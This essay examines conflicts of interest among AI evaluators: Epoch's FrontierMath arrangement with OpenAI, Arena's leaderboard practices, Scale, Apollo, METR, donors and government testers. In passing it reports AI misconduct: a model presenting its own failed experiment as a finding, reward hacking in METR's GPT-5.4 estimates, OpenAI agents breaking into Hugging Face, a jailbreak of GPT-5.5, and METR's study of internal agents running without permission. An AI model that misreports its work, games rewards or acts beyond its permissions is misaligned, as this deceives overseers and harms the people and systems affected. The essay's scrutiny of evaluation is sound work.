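The announcement left out OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's later correction, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owns them and can see the questions and solutions, apart from a reserved set. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on its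 own unfinished models as often as it liked, while its rivals couldn't. This is an advantage even if a company never trains on the problems, because it can try many changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score.

OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 got over 25% with "aggressive" computing settings. Epoch had asked before the November announcement for permission to name OpenAI, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

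The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, on how OpenAI had presented o3.

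Epoch's correction is more critical of Epoch than the apology was. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, but Epoch could still have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Many of them never learned this, so any mathematician among them who didn't want to help a developer improve its models had no chance to refuse.

The correction also weakens one of Besiroglu's assurances. He had said that Epoch could check OpenAI's results independently because it had a holdout set hidden from the company. According to the correction, Epoch was still finalising that set, which would contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set when OpenAI announced its score. Fifty problems allow only a rough check, since a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from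 about 13% to 37%. The check would detect a model that had memorised the other answers and could solve almost nothing new, but not a score inflated by a few points.

Epoch tested OpenAI's o3 within days of its release in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dates the results to 18 April. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the released model scored about 10%, and that OpenAI explained it had "tuned" o3 for speed. The December version had probably used more computing power.

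The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The low score is even slight evidence that o3 hadn't memorised the answers, because recalling an answer takes little computing power. But people who had heard the December figure would have expected a much better product than the one they could use. Epoch deserves credit for publishing the lower score so quickly when OpenAI was its customer.

The benchmark also had errors unrelated to OpenAI's access. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original set. A wrong answer in the key doesn't obviously favour anyone, since it lowers the score of every model that solves the problem correctly. But a model that had learned the key would sometimes repeat its mistakes, so Epoch could look for leaks by checking whether OpenAI's older models did this more often than rival models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath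 Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the same page as the benchmark.

OpenAI still uses FrontierMath to sell its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so the model missed about one. GPT-6 Astra also ranks first in Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests, so its lead in mathematics is unlikely to come only from OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

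### Epoch AI's other work for developers

After the FrontierMath affair, Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start of each project. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for four leading developers:

| Developer | Work by Epoch |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25); auditing its data and building a verifier for a related set of open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
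| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

These jobs create different incentives. OpenAI paid Epoch to write an exam that other companies' models also take. Google DeepMind and xAI had Epoch evaluate models. If those models were their own, this was ordinary developer-paid testing. Epoch has also tested a Google product on a benchmark whose core OpenAI owns, so both the product's maker and the benchmark's main owner were its customers.

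Epoch gives the size of most large donations but not of its commissions, and it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI has hired Epoch for three projects, but not what share of Epoch's income this work provides. Epoch says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, and that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on paid work.

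Its recent results are some evidence that it does. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are about level on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores.

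Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also criticised OpenAI's model in an earlier round, in October. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, they report that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 65% in that round, and the researchers also faulted the Claude model for a cluttered chart. Lee also reports mixed results for OpenAI's model in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch's general index, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

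An organisation anxious to keep OpenAI's business would probably have been vaguer about the failed experiment or not published the 17-point gap. But Anthropic has been a customer too, though apparently a smaller one, so the November ranking compared one customer with another. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks and graded the work by hand, so the results depend partly on their judgement.

They also had a personal stake, because they were deciding whether a machine could do their own jobs. This might make them strict with every model, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's did so much worse than Anthropic's. A few unflattering reports can't rule out favouritism elsewhere, but they do show that Epoch can publish unfavourable results about a company that pays it.

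### The case for charging developers

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a healthy evaluation industry needs fair pay. It therefore generally asks those it works for to pay a market rate, at least until a better arrangement exists.

This is a reasonable position. Testing takes skilled staff, and developers can afford to pay for it. A tester that works for free still needs funding, and may come to see its access to the model as a favour it should return. A contract at least sets out what each side owes. Epoch similarly tries to charge as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners.

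Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* draws the opposite lesson from Enron, the American energy company whose collapse also brought down its auditor. It argues that "financial dependence undermines oversight" and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Both sides would use developers' money, so they disagree mainly about whether the tested company should pay its tester directly. Researchers have studied this question in experiments with other kinds of auditor.

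Apollo has published four rules to limit the conflict. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to report good results. This is becoming a common standard, since the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions also cover such payments, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

But the next contract can still depend on the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester earns a fixed $500,000 for a report, under a contract that fully satisfies Apollo's rule, and expects another $2 million of work if the developer hires it again. If a harsh report cuts the chance of being rehired from 90% to 60%, it costs the tester $600,000 on average, more than the fee for the report.

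The strength of this pressure depends on how much the tester and the developer need each other. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, including Apollo, METR, SecureBio and Irregular. A developer that drops one can't easily find a replacement, which gives the tester some power. But outside testing is mostly voluntary, so a developer can also choose to go without it. Because few developers take part, a tester that loses a customer has few others to turn to. Concern for its reputation may keep a tester honest, but, as with an editorial firewall, only if outsiders can tell when a report is too favourable.

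Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and accepts only payment under those contracts. A developer therefore can't buy goodwill with a donation or influence with shares, but it could still pay a generous fee. Charging a fair market price should prevent this, but there are so few sellers that Apollo has few other prices to compare with its own.

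Employees with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of its evaluation. This rule addresses shares, but probably not friendships or hopes of a job there. It also can't remove an interest the whole staff shares. If developers' fees help pay everyone's salary, no employee without a financial interest is left to do the evaluation.

Finally, Apollo won't accept work that would lead to misrepresentation of its research. This gives its staff a reason to withdraw if a developer wants to rewrite a conclusion. The rule is harder to apply to emphasis, such as whether a worrying result appears in the summary or in an appendix, and Apollo can't use it to control which findings the developer quotes afterwards.

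None of the four rules limits how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer. A tester can afford to lose a customer that provides 5% of its income, but might have to close if it loses one that provides 50%. If Apollo published each large customer's share of its income, readers could judge the pressure on it better than they could from another promise of honesty.

### Arena and the companies it ranks

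A tester can depend on developers without charging them for a verdict. Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. Visitors enter a question and choose the better answer from two unnamed models. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. LMArena said it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models by May 2025.

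A ranking without the best-known models would attract few visitors, so Arena needs developers to take part. In return, developers get free human feedback and a place to try out models before release. In *Our response*, Arena says that it helps providers find their best models, "and that is a good thing".

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this service distorted the ranking. They assembled records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 to find unreleased models competing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could therefore publish only the best of many scores, as in the earlier example of five testers.

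The two sides disagree most about how much testing several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives two incompatible figures. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the detailed account. Arena correctly objects that the size of the gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. A 100-point gain from ten versions implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 implies only about 27.

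Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of a model without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. But the complaint still holds, because a company that can choose between scores will keep the higher one. With margins of error like these, the higher-scoring of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 22 points too high. Arena itself estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. More votes reduce the effect of luck, and Arena points out that the advantage shrinks further as new votes arrive.

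The researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Arena would say that voters had identified the better version, as they should in a good test.

Developers could learn to please Arena's voters without making their models more useful. In April 2025 it emerged that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human judges. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the publicly downloadable version to the site.

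Arena's first reply to the paper was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed, because this doesn't stop a company from submitting dozens of versions and releasing the winner. The fuller response disputes several other findings:

| Finding by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% | Mostly a difference in definition: adding models with downloadable parameters brings the paper's own figure to 38.6% |
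| Private testing of many versions was an unstated policy | The testing policy had been public since March 2024 | Only partly, since Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that everyone may test several versions |
| A few large companies got preferential treatment | Anyone can submit models, and Cohere had tested nine before release in 2025 | Both may be true if smaller developers didn't know they could ask |
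| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test was ArenaHard, 500 fixed questions marked by an AI model | Well: the gain in real Arena votes could be much smaller |

The critics have a conflict of interest too. Several work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena and which would benefit from rules that restricted its larger rivals. They disclose this, and their motives don't affect the number of Meta's entries. The conflict is a stronger reason to be cautious about the 100-point figure, which rests on their own assumptions.

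Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, for example three. Arena chose a milder remedy. If a company tests more than ten versions at once, Arena will label the winner's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes, so a company that tests ten avoids the label. If the score still includes 2,000 votes from before the release, about half of the advantage from luck remains when the label is removed.

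### When a developer owns the tester

Scale AI sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers while Scale was ranking their models. Scale keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favor Scale's customers.

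Scale could favour some models even if everyone there were honest. The people who write example answers for training may also grade the models, and may prefer answers that resemble their own. To simulate this, researchers used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the new models' replies to about 800 questions.

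Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. On an Arena-style scale, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers led the Claude-trained model by 7 points with GPT-4o as judge and trailed it by 81 with Claude as judge.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* calculates a "self-bias" of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o, and suggests that the difference may reflect how the two models judge. In fact, the percentages differ only because the same gap of 93 votes between the judges was divided by different totals. Without a neutral third judge, the experiment can't show which judge was biased, or whether both were. AI models may also be worse substitutes for human graders than the researchers hoped. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a company can unintentionally bias a ranking just by using similar people to write the training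 data and grade the test.

Meta added an ownership conflict when it took a large stake in Scale in June 2025. Scale now ranks models from one of its biggest shareholders alongside competitors' models. The stake alone doesn't show that Meta influences the results, and the study of film reviews found no bias in a similar situation. Readers can compare SEAL's rankings with those from similar tests run by organisations without a tie to Meta. If Meta's models began to do better on SEAL than on those tests, Scale would need to explain the difference.

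OpenAI announced in 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software that other companies use to test AI applications. Promptfoo's staff will no longer be outside testers once they work for OpenAI. The purchase also raises a different problem, because customers may still use Promptfoo's tools to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's. Those customers can write their own questions and run the tests themselves, so OpenAI has less control over the result than Scale has over a private leaderboard.

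OpenAI's influence would come mainly through the software's default settings, such as which faults it tests for and which AI model grades the answers. Customers comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's could use a third company's model to grade the answers and check a sample of the grades by hand.

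## Evaluators funded by donors and governments

Some evaluation organisations refuse developers' money, so they don't risk losing a contract when they publish a harsh report. Charities, wealthy individuals and governments fund them instead. But these funders have their own views about AI, and some have close ties to developers.

### METR's funding rules

METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models.

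The rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for funds, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an intermediate position in March 2026, when METR ruled out money from AI companies' executives and from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". METR added that it was much stricter in practice and had turned donations down.

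METR still gets free use of developers' models, in amounts it calls "significant", for evaluations, research and engineering. Free use for engineering is closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it, whereas free use during a test serves only to examine the model and does little for METR's finances. METR doesn't put a value on this help, so readers can't tell how much its costs would rise if a developer withdrew it.

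### Two organisations with looser rules

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit think tank that promotes outside audits of AI developers. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies among AVERI's donors. He says no donor provides a majority of its funding, and that five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it credits for their models. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and quotes Brundage defending the employees' gifts: "These are people who know where the bodies are buried".

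These donors may well want more scrutiny of their employers, but many employees own shares in the company they work for and could lose money from a damning audit. Brundage's assurance about single donors doesn't settle the matter, because ten employees of one developer count as ten donors. AVERI could settle it by publishing how much it receives from each company's staff.

AVERI mainly proposes standards and has only pilot audits planned, so its donors have few verdicts to influence. But a biased standard would affect every audit that used it. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer that writes its own standards. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees auditing as a way to check whether companies comply with those standards. This gives the insurer a business reason to want more auditing.

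Epoch AI accepts paid work from developers but gets most of its money from grants, mainly from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient gave it $22,732,096 in October 2026, the largest donation that Epoch lists. Coefficient's nine listed grants since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% by value of all donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower, since the list leaves out small gifts and fees for paid work.

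Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". This makes sense because an AI boom would increase both the need for Epoch's research and the cost of hiring people to do it. But investors use Epoch's work, and it has done research for Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, so a report of rapid progress could slightly raise the value of the shares it holds. Epoch doesn't name the stocks or say how much it holds, which matters because a broad fund creates a much weaker incentive than a large stake in one developer.

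### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expect to distribute about $1 billion of the couple's money for AI work in 2026. Coefficient acknowledges that it and the couple's foundation account for "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and says other donors could correct its blind spots.

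*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. An evaluator that loses such a funder's support may not find another. The comparison is imperfect, because Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others also pay for AI safety work. METR lists both of those funders among its supporters, but not Coefficient. However, Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, and an evaluator with several donors is less independent than it looks if they all take advice from the same people.

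Many of Coefficient's grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Other donors would have to give Epoch about $46 million more for Coefficient's share of its listed donations to fall to half. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors in other fields typically start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but AI may need a higher threshold because it has so few leading developers. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits revenue from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its total.

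A donor doesn't need as strict a limit as a client, because the donor's own product isn't being tested. The argument for the same limit is stronger when the donor's wealth depends on a developer.

### Links between donors and developers

Holden Karnofsky is the closest link between a major funder and a developer. He co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, and he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario, a former housemate of Karnofsky's, is its chief executive. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Anthropic confirmed this.

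Karnofsky had already discussed his conflict of interest in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, written when he moved to that think tank. He said that his new role gave him no authority over grants and that readers would have to decide how to weigh the conflict. He added that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed the measures he supported would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares he was exposed to through his marriage.

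By this account, Karnofsky gave up his authority over grants before he joined Anthropic, so his job there doesn't give the company a say in Coefficient's decisions. His former colleagues may still find it awkward to fund work that attacks his wife's company. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. A funder can turn down a campaign group for many reasons, and one refusal doesn't show which one applied. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so the publication had little to gain by printing the accusation.

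In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, about an impression that the organization serves Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's co-founders and employees may soon become much larger donors. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $38 billion in total if the company was worth $380 billion. In February 2026 Anthropic called for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. A non-profit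 that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's shareholders would benefit from a higher share price even if it owned no shares.

METR's ban on employees' gifts prevents the most direct form of this conflict. But METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview's, and Transformer expects Longview to receive donations from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gave to such a fund and its managers then chose METR, the incentive would be weaker than with a personal gift, because the employee wouldn't have directed the money to METR and might never know where it went. METR could remove this incentive by asking pooled funds to keep such donations separate.

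The technology site The Next Web extends this argument in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, warning that the budget for examining AI companies could shrink just as their share prices fall and the need for scrutiny grows. This is a forecast, since most of Coefficient's money still comes from the Facebook fortune. If it proves right, cash or government bonds would protect Epoch better than its AI stocks, which would lose value at the same time as its donors' wealth.

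The grant in the title went to Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. OpenAI chose the investigators, but it didn't provide the grant that sustains Redwood, so Redwood would not have closed if it had lost OpenAI's goodwill. METR also lists Greenblatt among its technical staff, which suggests that few people can do this work.

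### Bias towards leniency and towards alarm

Donors who pay for AI safety research usually do so because they think AI could be very dangerous. An evaluator that found little danger would weaken the case for its next grant. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI "have aged really well", so evidence of danger also supports the funder's past judgement. Other interests push the opposite way:

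| Interest | Likely effect on findings |
|---|---|
| Donors who fear AI | More alarm about AI in general |
| Demand for more evaluation | More alarm, especially about risks that testers can measure |
| Free use of a developer's models | Leniency towards that developer |
| Hope of gifts from a developer's staff | Leniency towards that developer, perhaps harshness towards its rivals |
| AI and semiconductor stocks | Overstated abilities, understated faults |

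These biases don't simply cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI as a whole and still be too kind to one company. If alarm raised every developer's risk rating by the same amount, readers could still trust the ranking but not the ratings, whereas favouritism would distort both.

A donor who fears powerful AI and a shareholder who hopes to profit from it can both favour a high score for ability. Epoch's main donor and its investments therefore both give it a reason to report fast progress. Epoch hasn't always done so. A month after Coefficient's largest grant, it published its unflattering November test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own daily work.

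METR also chose to publish a less dramatic figure for GPT-5.4 by excluding successes the model achieved through reward hacking, which roughly halved METR's estimate. Both organisations could easily have exaggerated but didn't, though one case from each can't rule out a bias towards alarm.

A shared outlook may affect which questions evaluators ask more than the answers they reach. Transformer notes that many people who monitor companies like Anthropic share much of the worldview of the companies' employees. A community that worries most about losing control of AI will pay for tests of that danger, and it may leave bad medical advice or unfair hiring tools to others. Every published result could then be accurate while the overall picture of AI's risks was incomplete, much as tobacco money funded sound research on causes of cancer other than smoking. More donors would help only if they were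 interested in different risks.

### Shares, past jobs and job offers

An organisation whose funding poses no conflict of interest can still employ people who own part of the company under test. Apollo Research recuses such people from the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose a weaker rule, under which a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company and should disclose any indirect conflicts, such as shares held through a fund. Other team members could own shares directly if they disclosed them.

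These evaluators don't bar everyone with ties to AI developers, because many experts in advanced AI hold equity in those companies and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Experts can't always sell their shares quickly, since former employees of private companies may have no buyer. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, but the company chose the timing.

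Apollo's rule is safer when someone else can do the work. Under the weaker rule, a specialist with a large shareholding might run the most important test, and a lead auditor with less expertise might have to accept the result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Lead auditors who have to sign have a reason to check the specialist's work, but they may still lack the expertise to do so. A second specialist without shares could repeat the decisive part of the test.

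The same proposal recommends a cooling-off period before people who recently worked at a developer can audit it. If that would exclude too many experts, these people could do a narrow technical job under someone else's lead. Former employees know where problems are likely to be, but they may feel loyalty or resentment towards their old company, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict.

The hope of a future job with a developer can also influence an evaluator. In its earlier appeal, METR said that it competes directly with developers for staff and that their "skyrocketing" pay limits its recruiting. Kahn reports that developers often make lucrative offers to the few people qualified to audit them. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have also struggled to keep staff.

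The prospect of a job at the tested company can influence an evaluator more than owning its shares. For example, an evaluator who earns $300,000 might own $500,000 of the company's shares and have a chance of a $900,000 job there. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 2%, the evaluator loses $10,000. If it also cuts the chance of the job by five percentage points, the evaluator loses another $30,000 on average for every year the job would have lasted. Apollo would recuse this evaluator because of the shares, but a colleague with no shares and the same chance of a job could take over.

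A developer might hire someone who impresses it by finding a serious fault. Testers then have a reason to look for clever technical failures, but less reason to criticise the managers who would hire them. Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for auditors who leave to join a developer. This would reduce the temptation, but it would make evaluation a less attractive career when non-profits already struggle to recruit.

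### Government testers

Public funding means a tester doesn't have to depend on money from customers or philanthropists. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need developers' fees. It has produced results that developers would be unlikely to advertise, including the universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Epoch's October grant was more than twice CAISSI's annual budget, though it may have to last several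 years.

CAISSI evaluates advanced models and takes part in the administration's framework for testing them before release. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

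In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that political staff could change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

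Neither report gives an example of the White House changing a finding, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change. Members of Congress were already asking about the halt in August, so the plan reported in October can't have been the original cause. White House involvement may have begun earlier, though. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that, about six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

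CAISI's leaders also have little job security. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. A director who can be dismissed that quickly has a reason to avoid findings the administration would dislike, even if the centre's funding is secure.

Public funding therefore changes the source of the conflict of interest more than it removes the conflict. The White House says it wants to ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. A government with that aim might play down faults in American models and emphasise those in foreign ones. Researchers could look for this bias by comparing CAISI's reports on similar American and Chinese models, much as Kedia and Kim compared newspapers' coverage of rival companies. They can do so only if the centre publishes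 the reports. British ministers may have a similar interest if they want AI companies to invest in Britain.

Some private evaluators now also receive government money. The UK institute is one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models, pays both METR and Epoch AI for technical advice. A regulator may welcome evidence that its rules are necessary, so this money could encourage evaluators to overstate risks. METR describes its European contract as a small part of its income, which limits the pressure.

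Governments also have a stronger reason than developers to want dangers found, because voters may blame them for a disaster. The American car safety agency crash-tests vehicles and publishes the data, so buyers and manufacturers can examine its results. The UK institute and CAISSI are both publicly funded, yet CAISSI has stopped publishing. Who can dismiss a tester's director and who decides whether its findings are published matter more here than who funds it.

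## How control over access limits what testers can say

Testers who take no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access to the products they test. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". A company can stop much of that work by closing METR's account.

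One reader commented under METR's summary of the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is roughly right wherever no law requires the company to give evaluators access.

### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

Anyone with a public account can test the product that customers use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three deeper levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. White-box access lets the tester study all the model's internal activity and retrain the model, and retraining can bring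 out abilities that safety training had hidden.

Access to the model doesn't show how the company uses it. For that, a tester needs the company's documents, staff and live systems.

| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | How the product treats customers | What the model can do without its safety filters |
| Black-box, before release | Whether the model shows a dangerous ability when questioned | Whether another method would bring out more |
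| Grey-box | More precise estimates from the same questions | Whether retraining would reveal hidden abilities |
| White-box | How capable the model is after retraining | How the company uses and monitors it |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its safety claims | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |
| Live systems and staff | Whether safeguards work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

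Limited access weakens reassuring findings much more than alarming ones. A tester who catches a model helping with a cyberattack has shown that it can happen, even if their access was limited, but one who finds nothing may not have tested enough. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, a tester who asks 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 questions, so the number of questions an account allows can determine whether the tester sees the misbehavior.

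How much time testers get matters too. Charnock and Tlaie's group reports that outside testers have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A tester in a hurry may also exaggerate a danger, because there is no time to rerun a surprising test.

The developer also chooses which version to share. METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release, but they couldn't retrain it and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, which METR quotes, that the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the dangerous behaviour the testers were looking for.

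### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, and answered detailed questions about how the company used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, but the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose.

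None of the four companies had the right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. These terms were an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, and some later agreements required it to submit reports for approval.

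Other terms favoured the companies. Any of them could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a developer missing from the report refused, left or was never invited. As a hypothetical example, if half of all developers had a serious weakness, and half of those left early compared with a tenth of the others, about 64% of the developers that stayed would have no serious weakness, up from 50% of all developers. The report would then make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence were true.

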